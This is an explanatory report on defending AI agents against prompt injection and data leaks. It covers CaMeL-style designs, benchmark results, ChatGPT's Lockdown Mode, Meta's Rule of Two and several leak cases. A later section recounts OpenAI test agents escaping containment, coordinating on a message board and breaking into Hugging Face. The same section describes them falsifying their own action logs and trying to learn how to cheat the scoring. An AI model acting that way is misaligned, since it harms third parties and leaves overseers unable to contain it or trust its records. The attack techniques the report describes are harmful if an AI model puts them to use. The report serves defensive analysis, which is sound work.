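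Choi and colleagues then added 108 of these attacks to AgentDojo and tested several defences with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Ordinary planted orders succeeded only 0.2% of the time even without extra defences, because developers had trained the model to resist them. False facts succeeded 49.1% of the time. A detector for planted orders made no difference because the text contained none.

Choi and colleagues tested CaMeL in three forms. With two models but no policies, it let through 25.0% of the attacks, which confirms DeepMind's criticism of Willison's original design. With its normal policies, it still let through 23.1%. They traced this result to a programming mistake that removed a value's label when the quarantined model extracted it from untrusted text. In its strict form, CaMeL also tracks indirect influence, such as when an untrusted value decides whether a later step runs. That version stopped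 every attack but completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% for the unprotected agent.

That is a much larger drop than seven points. The two results are not directly comparable, because Choi and colleagues used a different model and added policies covering the agent's final answer to the user, but the size of the drop clearly depends on how strictly CaMeL applies the labels. Much ordinary work means acting on facts that other people supply, and a system that refuses to do so will block many legitimate tasks.

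### Attackers who know the design

Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks broke defences that tried to make models resist or recognise hostile text. Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have also tested systems such as CaMeL and FIDES mainly on fixed attacks. Ordinary software enforces these systems' rules, so an attacker who knows the rules cannot use hostile text to override them, but might reach the same goal through actions the rules allow.

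Progent checks each action against rules about the tools and inputs a task may use. A language model writes those rules, so a small test of Progent included an adaptive attack designed to mislead that model. Standard attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The adaptive attack did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. Progent also cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and needed about 15 times as many calls to the model.

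This is encouraging but weak evidence. The agent ran on a small model, the test used only eight tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings, and the adaptive attack may have been poor. The researchers state these limits plainly, but they work for LaunchSafe, which is building its own security tools on the same principle.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a better balance between safety and usefulness. PACE checks each action just before it runs, comparing its effects with the authority implied by the user's request. Across eight benchmarks it reduced task completion by at most three percentage points, and an adaptive search failed on all 30 targets outside the user's authority. By the earlier formula, 30 failures are still consistent with a success rate of up to about 10%. PACE's mathematical guarantees apply to a stricter version than the one its developers tested. The tested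 version can restore an action that one of its checks has blocked, which probably helps it complete more tasks.

### What a proof can guarantee

Unlike a test, a proof can cover attacks that nobody has thought of. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) created LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, and proved that it tracks labels correctly. They wrote the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Their theorems cover the program that runs the agent, so a programmer cannot introduce an error while translating the proven design into working software.

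The property they proved is called noninterference. Let *s* and *s*′ be two possible values of a secret, such as two bank balances, and let everything else stay the same. For every output *o* that an outsider can observe, the system must satisfy

P(*o* | *s*) = P(*o* | *s*′)

If changing the secret never changes the probability of any visible output, an outsider learns nothing about the secret from the output. The definition uses probabilities because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Similarly, changing untrusted text must not affect what the agent does in places reserved for trusted data.

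FIDES offers a weaker guarantee. It blocks the direct copying of secrets but doesn't prevent an observer from inferring them from the agent's choices. If a user tells an agent to email the bank whenever the balance falls below $1,000, anyone who can tell that it sent an email learns something about the balance. Costa and colleagues accepted this because stopping all such inferences would make the agent nearly useless. CaMeL had no comparable proof, and Garby and colleagues found that secrets could leak through parts of the system that its label-tracking did not cover. CaMeL's designers had also reported leaks of this kind.

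Even the LLMbda proof has exceptions. It does not cover what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes. Programmers can also mark untrusted data as trusted, because real tasks sometimes need this. The proof ensures that such a step appears explicitly in the program and does not weaken the protection of secrets, but it cannot show that the decision was wise or that someone labelled the data correctly.

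Garby and colleagues also built an agent in their language and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. It resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. Turning the checks on halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed, probably because paying a bill usually means using an account number from the bill itself, which a strict policy treats as untrusted outside data.

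### Tasks that change along the way

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after reading something. An agent that always sticks to its first plan can therefore score well on AgentDojo and still fail at much real work. For example, a shopping site may ask the customer to log in before paying, and then email a one-time code. Both steps begin with an outside instruction that the agent should follow.

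Li, Wen and colleagues built AgentDyn, a set of 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. Every task includes helpful outside instructions and requires the agent to change its plan. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as those in AgentDojo. The table shows some of the results. All the agents used GPT-4o except Meta SecAlign, which is a model trained to resist planted instructions.

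| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting (marks outside text) | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| PIGuard (detects planted instructions) | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT (makes a plan, then checks changes to it) | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Meta SecAlign | 55.0% | 9.0% |

CaMeL also completed no tasks with the other three models in the main comparison. When the agent discovers partway through a task that it needs another step, CaMeL does not add that step to the program. CaMeL's perfect security score means little here, because an attacker has little to hijack in an agent that never finishes a task.

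The result probably makes CaMeL look worse than it is. The testers told every agent to finish without asking the user for confirmation, but CaMeL relies on asking when a policy does not settle the matter. CaMeL also needs policies written for each setting, which is why *AutoDojo* (2026), a later study of defences, left it out of its own AgentDyn tests. *AutoDojo* classified 18 of the 60 requests as fully specified, meaning that the user states both the action and its details. CaMeL failed on those too, so some of its failures may come from how the testers set it up. Three of AgentDyn's creators also helped to build DRIFT, which did best among the systems that restrict an agent's actions.

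Meta SecAlign completed far more tasks than any of those systems. This is only limited evidence that training the model is the better approach, because the attacks in AgentDyn were fixed and fairly simple, and 9% of them still succeeded. Narisetty and colleagues report that the same kind of defence failed 96% of the time against Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks.

### Who writes the policies and who answers the questions

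The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users would have to write and maintain policies on which addresses are safe, who may read each file and which actions need approval. This worries Willison, who finds such policies hard to get right even after two decades of work on application security. A company's security staff could write them for a limited set of tools, but a private person with a mailbox, three bank accounts and a dozen apps probably could not.

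Labels can also be wrong. Narisetty and colleagues note that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. Most of these systems also trust whatever the user types, so a user who pastes in text from a hostile website unintentionally marks it as trusted.

*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAP, a system that doesn't need policies written in advance. GAAP prompts the user the first time an agent tries to give a particular piece of information to a particular recipient, then saves the answer. If a user lets an airline have her passport number, GAAP won't prompt her again when she next checks in. GAAP also records what the airline has received, so if she later asks the agent to email the airline's confirmation to a friend, it treats the confirmation as possibly containing her passport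 number.

In the developers' tests, GAAP blocked every attempt to extract private data and reduced task success by at most 10%. Its protection doesn't depend on the model, or even the user's request, being free of attacks. With *m* pieces of information and *n* recipients, users could get at most *m* × *n* questions, and most combinations will never arise. However, GAAP controls only who receives information. A hijacked agent could still cancel the flight, so users would need another system to limit harmful actions.

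Outsiders can also get private information by asking an agent for it. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that answer messages for their owners. They found that requests disguised as ordinary shared work extracted 44% to 76% of the protected items from an assistant with strict written rules about consent. Their system, FlowSeal, labels private records by owner and checks everything the assistant writes or shares. It reduced leaks to between 0% and 3.3% and completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. But a language model still judges whether an outgoing text reveals a protected record, so that part of the check is not guaranteed to work.

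Systems such as CaMeL combine features of agents and narrow tools. For each request, CaMeL's general model writes a small program with fixed inputs and a fixed set of actions, which is in effect a narrow tool for one job. This lets the user ask for almost anything while each job runs under tight limits. The approach suits many tasks an assistant might do with private data, such as sending a named file to a known person or adding up last month's bills. It suits coding agents less well, because they constantly write new commands in response to what they find. Stanley and colleagues built GAAP for personal assistants partly because these assistants use a stable set of well-defined tools, which are easier to analyse.

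Narisetty and colleagues think the deepest unsolved problem is handling tasks in which outside text must lead to an action. Their example is an assistant that reads an email and, if it is a meeting request, adds the meeting to the calendar. A designer could make this fairly safe by letting the quarantined model return only a date, a time and a yes or no, so the worst outcome would be a false appointment. A request such as "do whatever Bob's email asks" is much harder to make safe, because the user has given the email's author authority over the agent. The software can limit which actions are possible or ask the user about each one, but it can't keep outside text from controlling the agent when the user has asked the agent to obey it.

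## ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode and blocking the ways data can leave

CaMeL and similar systems need a redesigned agent and detailed policies. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting in ChatGPT, is much simpler. The model can still read private data and text that an attacker has planted, but the software around it blocks most of the ways data could leave. Of the three elements in Willison's lethal trifecta, Lockdown Mode targets only the ability to send data out.

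OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode on 13 February 2026 for organisations on its Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans. On 4 June it began offering it to personal accounts and to businesses that manage their own subscriptions.

### What the mode turns off

The help page for the setting, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, lists the restrictions.

| Function | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Saved copies of pages only, which may be missing or out of date |
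| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web, but can still generate them and read uploaded ones |
| Deep research, which writes long reports from many web sources | Off |
| Agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks online | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | No network access, even with the user's approval |
| File downloads | ChatGPT can't download files to analyse, but can use files the user uploads |
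| Connected apps on personal accounts | No live access or changes that conflict with the mode's protections, and no personal finance or shopping features |
| Connected apps on company-managed accounts | Administrators choose which apps and actions to allow |

These limits are deterministic controls, so nothing the model reads can change them. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) gives browsing as an example. A hijacked model could hide a secret in the address of a live page it requests. Lockdown Mode lets the model open only saved copies, so no request leaves OpenAI's network and even an attacker with full control of the model receives nothing. OpenAI turned off some features because it could not give a strong guarantee of this kind for them. The restriction on images blocks the type of route that EchoLeak used.

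Lockdown Mode does not stop planted text in a saved page or uploaded file from reaching the model, where it can still distort an answer. Suppose a buyer uploads bids from three suppliers, and one bid contains a hidden instruction to rank it first. Lockdown Mode should keep the rival bids from leaking, but the buyer may still get bad advice and choose the wrong supplier.

OpenAI does not guarantee that Lockdown Mode will prevent data leaks. It warns that risk may remain from apps that are still switched on, unforeseen combinations of features, and new techniques. The mode also doesn't affect network access in Codex, which developers have to restrict separately.

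Users can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, which makes it easier to use. But the mode doesn't change how ChatGPT's memory works, so an unlocked chat might draw on private facts that ChatGPT saved during a locked one.

### Why it is optional

OpenAI says most users do not need Lockdown Mode. It designed the mode for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, who are likely to attract skilled attackers and are willing to give up features for more protection. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, said losing those features was worthwhile for people at higher risk because of who they are, what they work on or the data they handle.

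OpenAI wants everyone else to decide for themselves which risks to take. It labels certain network features "Elevated Risk" and acknowledges that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address the risks of those features.

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, praised Lockdown Mode because it does not depend on an AI system that an attacker could also fool. But he inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a sufficiently determined data thief. His inference seems right, and OpenAI's account of the "Elevated Risk" features supports it.

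The default settings include some protection against leaks. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a check on the addresses that ChatGPT opens by itself. A separate program collects public web addresses, as a search engine does, without access to anyone's conversations. If an address is in that collection, it is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets, and ChatGPT can open it. If not, the software either prompts the model to look elsewhere or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

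OpenAI chose this check over a list of trusted sites partly because many trusted sites automatically redirect visitors to other sites. It also worried that a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would click through them without thinking. But its own check sometimes relies on a warning too, and most testers in Anthropic's study approved a clearly dangerous command. Lockdown Mode protects people better because it leaves them fewer of these decisions.

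### Whether prompt injection can be solved

Two months before it announced Lockdown Mode, OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI had trained a model to attack the agent in its web browser by trial and error. In one attack the model found, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent read a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist the newly discovered attacks.

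The post also says that the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees difficult. Lockdown Mode's guarantees are consistent with this because they cover what the surrounding software will let the model do, not how the model will respond to planted text.

OpenAI has since become more optimistic about its models but does not appear to have withdrawn the December statement. In March, OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) predicted that a maximally intelligent model will resist manipulation better than a person, but added that using such a model will not always be feasible or affordable. Since people still fall for scams, a model could do better than people and still be vulnerable.

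The March post recommends designing systems so that a successful attack does limited harm. It compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer knows that some customers will deceive the worker, so its software limits how much the worker can refund. The post also describes a 2025 attack on ChatGPT that was written like a routine business email and worked in half of OpenAI's tests. According to OpenAI, filters usually miss such emails because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie.

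In June, OpenAI wrote on its Lockdown Mode help page that prompt injection "is not currently a major risk", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more*. By early December, OpenAI had changed the page to call prompt injection a known security risk for any AI system that processes untrusted content.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's models have become better at resisting attacks. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol failed the company's hardest test of direct attacks one-sixth as often as its best model from four months earlier, and calls GPT-6 Astra significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. These gains make successful attacks rarer, but they don't contradict the view that some will always succeed.

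Ariel Fogel, an OWASP researcher, also called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" at a security conference in June (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to reduce both the likelihood and the impact of prompt injection (Particle News, *OpenAI says prompt injection is a lasting threat to AI browsers*), which fits David C's advice to plan for attacks that succeed.

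### Meta's Rule of Two

A company that accepts this advice still has to decide what to restrict. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes a general rule for use until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
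- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

A new session starts without the previous session's text, so instructions planted earlier are gone unless the agent saved them. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent should not act autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or the designer must provide some other reliable check.

Meta drew on the lethal trifecta and on a similar rule for Chromium, the open-source browser project behind Google Chrome. The Chromium rule, which Willison dates to 2019 in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, allows a piece of code to combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy input, high privilege and a programming language prone to dangerous memory errors.

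Meta's rule covers more than the trifecta because property C includes messages as well as changes, such as deleting a database or making a payment. Lockdown Mode keeps properties A and B and removes much of C.

Meta applies the rule to several hypothetical agents. The table shows Meta's restrictions for three of them, including three alternatives for the email assistant, and the drawbacks of each restriction.

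| Agent | Restriction | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Email assistant | A: it reads only mail from trusted senders | Help with mail from new customers and other strangers |
| Email assistant | B: it has no sensitive data, for example because it runs in a test account | Nearly all its value for a real inbox |
| Email assistant | C: it writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | The ability to answer new people by itself |
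| Web researcher | B: it uses a sealed browser with no logged-in accounts, and receives little private information beyond the request | Research that needs subscriptions, private mail or company files |
| Coding agent | A: software filters everything it reads by author, and people review material the filter wrongly blocked | Quick use of public documentation and strangers' bug reports |

For the email assistant, restricting C is the least disruptive option. The assistant can still read and summarise everything and draft replies, and people often want to check a message to a stranger anyway. Restricting A is also less secure than it looks, because a trusted colleague may forward a stranger's text.

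The web researcher can recover some of what it loses. Meta suggests that an agent could start on the open web without private data, then permanently switch off its outside communication before opening internal files. An analyst's agent could collect competitors' prices, then compare them with the company's own costs. It could not return to the web, so it would need to gather everything in advance.

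Meta's coding agent works inside a company's infrastructure and changes live systems with little human involvement. Cutting an agent off from text written by strangers would have prevented the attack on Cline, which began with a public bug report. But many programmers want an agent that can read such reports.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes a coding agent that can read untrusted text, inspect code, run approved tests and propose a fix, but cannot put the fix into production. If the agent follows hostile text and tries to disable a security test, the company's software blocks the change. The agent may still waste time or propose something harmful, and the company loses the speed of an agent that can finish the job alone.

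Meta says the rule is not enough by itself. It does not prevent an agent's own mistakes, and a user may approve a harmful action without reading the request. The rule also suits background tasks poorly, because frequent approvals would defeat their purpose. Meta is researching whether other AI models could supervise these tasks. That would reduce interruptions, but the protection would depend on a model's judgment, as it does in Claude Code's auto mode.

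### Leaks through permitted destinations

To keep an agent useful, designers usually let it send data out, but only to destinations on an approved list. Security researchers have found ways such lists can fail in three products, and Willison summarises their findings.

**Salesforce Agentforce (September 2025).** Agentforce answers questions about a company's customer records. A stranger could plant instructions in those records through a public enquiry form. Salesforce allowed images to load only from trusted domains, but one domain on its list had expired. Researchers at Noma Security registered it and received data about sales leads. Salesforce corrected the list and added a mechanism to stop the agent from producing links to untrusted domains.

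**Claude Cowork (January 2026).** By default, Anthropic's agent for office work could contact only certain domains, including Anthropic's own. The security firm PromptArmor showed that a hijacked agent could upload a user's files to Anthropic's service under an attacker's account. The domain restriction allowed this because it did not distinguish between Anthropic's customers. To close this kind of gap, the software must also check which account will receive the data.

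**Microsoft Copilot Cowork (May 2026)** could email its own user without approval. These emails could leak data even though they went only to the data's owner, because they could contain images from outside servers. When the user opened the email, the request for an image could give an attacker links for downloading the user's files. The remedy is to block outside images in messages the agent writes, or to require approval before it sends them.

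In all three cases, the software enforced its rule correctly, but the rule relied on a false assumption about what a permitted action could do. Salesforce assumed that a domain still had the same owner, Anthropic assumed that its own service was a safe destination, and Microsoft assumed that a message to the user would stay with the user.

Exact rules about web addresses can have gaps too. The ordinary Claude chatbot was supposed to open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, but it could also follow links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026, Willison described how the researcher Ayush Paul had used this to extract a user's name, city and employer. Anthropic closed the gap by stopping the chatbot from following those links, which also made it less useful for browsing.

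Researchers at the security firm Check Point got data out despite Lockdown Mode by using a flaw in how ChatGPT displayed web page previews, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*. OpenAI has fixed the flaw. In March, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) had reported another overlooked connection, from the supposedly isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code.

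These failures differ from those of a classifier, which an attacker may eventually get past with enough attempts. A deterministic rule gives the same result every time, so repeating a blocked attack achieves nothing. But once someone finds a gap in the rule, attacks through it will keep working until the developer fixes it. The developer can close that gap for good, whereas training a model to resist one attack may not stop a reworded version.

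Blocking the ways data can leave is therefore more reliable when there are few of them. A tool with no network connection and a plain-text display is easy to check. ChatGPT has many features that can contact other computers, and each new one may add another way for data to leave.

### How much usefulness survives

In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can still draft, translate, explain, analyse uploaded files and search saved pages. It loses most of its ability to act, which makes it much more like Karnofsky's tool than like an agent. Willison considers the ability to send data out by far the easiest part of the trifecta to remove without making a system much less useful. That is true of work that ends with an answer, but much less true of booking a trip or managing an inbox, which require contacting someone.

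A lawyer who wants to compare the other side's draft contract with her client's confidential notes would lose almost nothing in Lockdown Mode, because she can upload both documents and doesn't need live web access. She also has reason to worry about planted instructions, since an opponent wrote the contract. A journalist reading leaked files or an executive reviewing a merger is in a similar position. Someone who mainly uses ChatGPT to shop or research current events would lose much of their reason to use it.

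Whether Lockdown Mode is worth using depends on how much a theft would cost, as did the earlier choice between an agent and a tool. In an invented example, if the mode prevented a theft that had a 0.1% chance of happening each year, it would be worth $2,000 a year to a lawyer who could lose $2 million, but only $5 to someone who could lose $5,000. The lawyer's risk of theft is probably also higher, since attackers have more to gain from her.

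Better models lower the chance of data theft for everyone. In June, Willison (2026) described a test in which people emailed an OpenClaw agent about 6,000 times trying to make it reveal a secret, and none succeeded. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with explicit rules against obeying instructions in email. If the attempts were independent, the success rate for similar attacks was probably below about 0.05%. That is reassuring for ordinary users, but a skilled attacker with a valuable target might try something different.

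As an intermediate option, company administrators can leave selected apps on. OpenAI advises them to avoid untrusted apps and any action whose results an attacker might see. For example, adding an entry to a private calendar is much safer than commenting on a public web page. Even a read-only app adds to the data an attacker could steal, so each one makes it more important to block the remaining ways data can leave.

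OpenAI warns in its guide for companies that employees may turn to less supervised alternatives if controls make legitimate work difficult. An employee who can't use agent mode at work might install OpenClaw, which has far more access and fewer limits, on a laptop. A company that imposes Lockdown Mode therefore needs to offer an approved way to do the work that the mode blocks.

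## The Hugging Face break-in and agents that misbehave without an attacker

Lockdown Mode guards against an outsider who takes control of a model. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, without an outsider directing them. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in a closed environment and had tried to cut them off from the internet and from each other. The incident shows what an agent may do without an attacker, and how well ordinary software limits contain a capable model.

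Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers the whole incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, focuses on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July and why.

### From a spreadsheet to a break-in

The trouble began on 8 May, during training, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files stored online but had no internet access. It tried and failed to reach the internet through an internal server that supplied agents with software. Four days later another agent, which lacked a different file, left a note on the same server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board.

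OpenAI had several chances to stop what followed.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the server | An internal team noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrative control of the server | Staff investigated an alert and decided not to stop the test |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the server, causing an outage | Took it offline and fixed the flaw behind the takeover |
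| 8–13 July | Set up a new message board, got out through another flaw and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack |
| 19 July | Gained administrative control of some of OpenAI's research computers | Investigated an alert, stopped the tests and, the next day, found the link to Hugging Face |

OpenAI believed its repairs in early July had solved the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

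The test was ExploitGym, in which a model must attack a practice program through one specified flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They used login keys that people had left exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own code on its servers, take more passwords and keys, copy four private code repositories and download some users' private data.

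Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own, the public broadcaster KQED reported. It disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, still unaware of its role, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

The agents had also used an account at another storage service and broken into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised users to replace their access keys and said the company had reported the break-in to law enforcement.

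Fifteen states also jointly demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, and Alabama issued a subpoena in August. California sued on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

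### What the agents were after

Many ExploitGym tasks are probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's tests, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent with an impossible task had to give up or cheat, and OpenAI had trained the main model involved to be highly persistent.

METR found that within hours, the agents had a way to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. But they expected the scoring program to check how they got it and disqualify them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI never had such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without breaking into anything.

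The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. They reasoned that learning how to cheat would help the whole group. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

At least 96 agents also falsified small parts of the records of their own actions, apparently to test ways of fooling the scoring program. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. But METR found the false entries in records that OpenAI had supplied, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement.

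OpenAI traces much of this behaviour to training, which had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles. In one exercise, an agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the practice site had no way to do this. The agent took full control of the computer it was using, changed the time and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely in future.

METR's evidence has limits. OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The seven questions that METR and OpenAI agreed on did not include how the behaviour arose in training. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Its three investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, which often adopted the viewpoint of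 the agents it was reviewing. The broad outline is still well supported, since OpenAI and Hugging Face had independently found some of the same stolen keys. The account of the agents' motives is less certain, because it depends on the agents' written reasoning and on another model's reading of it.

### Why separating trusted from untrusted text does not help

CaMeL keeps an attacker's text away from the model that plans the work, but it relies on that model trying to do what the user wants. At OpenAI, the original task came from a legitimate source and the model itself came up with the harmful plan, so a system like CaMeL would have trusted the plan. A detector for planted instructions would have found none when the first agents started looking for a way out.

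The case is less clear for some of the agents that joined later. Agents that reached the message board read requests and assignments from other agents, and METR notes that they may have taken these as instructions. Labelling the messages as untrusted might have kept some of these agents out of the attack, but it would not have stopped the agents that started the board.

Limits on what an agent can do protect against misbehaviour as well as hijacking. OpenAI had restricted these agents, but they got out because the software meant to contain them had previously unknown flaws.

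### What a hacking test shows about office work

The test differed from ordinary use in ways that made an attack more likely. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity, and given some agents far more time to reason than its products allow. Agents that could work longer were more likely to join the message board. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

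The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave models the instructions and software it uses in its products, and their tendency to break into systems outside the test fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also found that Auto-review, the Codex feature that checks an agent's actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each case the company tried.

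Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough for a product with many users. If, hypothetically, 2% of agents would attack a forbidden system under test conditions, the reduction would leave 0.02%, or 20 in every 100,000. Most office tasks would give an agent much less reason to attack anything. But agents can share what they find, so one agent's discovery may make the next break-in easier.

The case therefore can't be used to estimate how often an email assistant would go wrong. But it shows that agents can take serious, deliberate steps outside their task when they meet an obstacle, and the spreadsheet incident in May suggests that the obstacle need not involve hacking. Other companies have seen related behaviour, including the harmful actions that auto mode stopped inside Anthropic. METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies before its August report, according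 to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Treating the model as an insider

Companies already have to protect themselves from people with legitimate access. An employee might steal data, fall for a scam or delete the wrong file, so employers restrict what each person can reach and keep records of what they do. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on personnel security, applied this thinking to AI before the Hugging Face incident. It argued that conventional cyber security is necessary against outside attacks on AI systems but cannot solve the problem of AI insiders.

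Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made the same comparison in an essay posted on X on 10 October, *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026). He points out that engineers can trace the behaviour of ordinary software to particular lines of code but cannot explain a model's actions in the same way. A company that deploys a model remains responsible for what the model does, whatever the developer promises. Nadella would therefore "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". One company might supply the model, but its customer would decide what the model may read and do, using external controls that the model cannot alter.

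Nadella does not assume that models are malicious. In his view, any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or come under someone else's control. His essay lists seven principles, and several of them apply directly to the July incident:

- **Independent checks.** No model should be the only one to verify its own work. METR's use of GPT-5.6 Sol to study other copies of GPT-5.6 Sol broke this rule, although METR disclosed the problem.
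- **Tamper-proof records.** People should be able to reconstruct what happened without relying on the model's account. The agents' interest in changing their own records shows why.
- **An emergency brake.** An authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test on 27 June but decided that they did not need to, so a company also has to settle in advance when someone must use the brake.
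- **Disclosure.** Companies should quickly tell the people affected and share what went wrong. Hugging Face learned where the attack had come from a week after it ended.

Nadella also wants models to reason in text that people can read, but warns that this text may not reflect how a model reached its decision. He writes that companies can use one model to watch another, but may end up with one black box inside another. This is a fair criticism of auto mode, where a classifier supervises an agent and nobody fully understands either.

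The comparison with employees has weaknesses. A company can check a job applicant's history, and fear of dismissal or prison deters most people from theft. Neither safeguard has an obvious equivalent for a model. Human insiders also rarely act together in large numbers, whereas copies of one model have the same tendencies, and hundreds of them joined the July attack within hours. *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* argues that AI combines two difficult problems, because AI systems need broad and detailed access, as insiders do, and can outnumber the defenders, as outside attackers can.

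### An expense agent with its own identity

Nine days after Nadella's essay, Microsoft described how a company could put these ideas into practice. Abdo (2026), in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, proposes giving every agent an identity separate from that of the employee who uses or sponsors it. Brown (2026), in *The Insider Problem*, quotes the main rule, that an agent should "begin with no authority" and receive only what an approved task needs, only while the task lasts.

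Abdo's example is an agent that handles expense claims. Many assistants simply act through their user's account, so an expense agent set up by a finance manager could open everything the manager can, including payroll. Under Microsoft's scheme, which Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) sets out in more detail, the process would run roughly as follows:

1. The company registers the agent under its own identity, with a stated purpose and a named person who is responsible for it.
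2. When claims arrive, the agent receives permission to read them, compare them with the expenses policy and approve routine payments. The identity is permanent, but these permissions expire.
3. The system records what the agent did, under what authority, and what changed as a result.
4. If the agent tries to open payroll, the software refuses, even if the finance manager has access.

The agent can still approve a fake claim. An employee might submit a convincing forged receipt, or hide an instruction in one, and the agent would have the permissions it needed to pay. It could also make the same mistake with no attacker involved. Brown points out that the limits would keep the agent away from payroll, so the damage would be limited to wrongful reimbursements.

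Those could still add up. If the agent may approve up to *c* dollars per claim and *n* claims a day, and nobody notices the fraud for *d* days, then

maximum loss = *c* × *n* × *d*

With a limit of $200 per claim, 50 claims a day and a monthly check of the accounts, the company could lose $300,000 between checks. A daily limit of $1,000 on all approvals would reduce that to $30,000, and checking the accounts weekly as well would reduce it to $7,000. These figures are invented, but they show that a company needs to limit the amounts an agent can approve and the time between checks, as well as the kinds of action the agent can take. The claims are also private. A clinic receipt may reveal an illness, so the agent should not be able to send claims to anyone outside the process.

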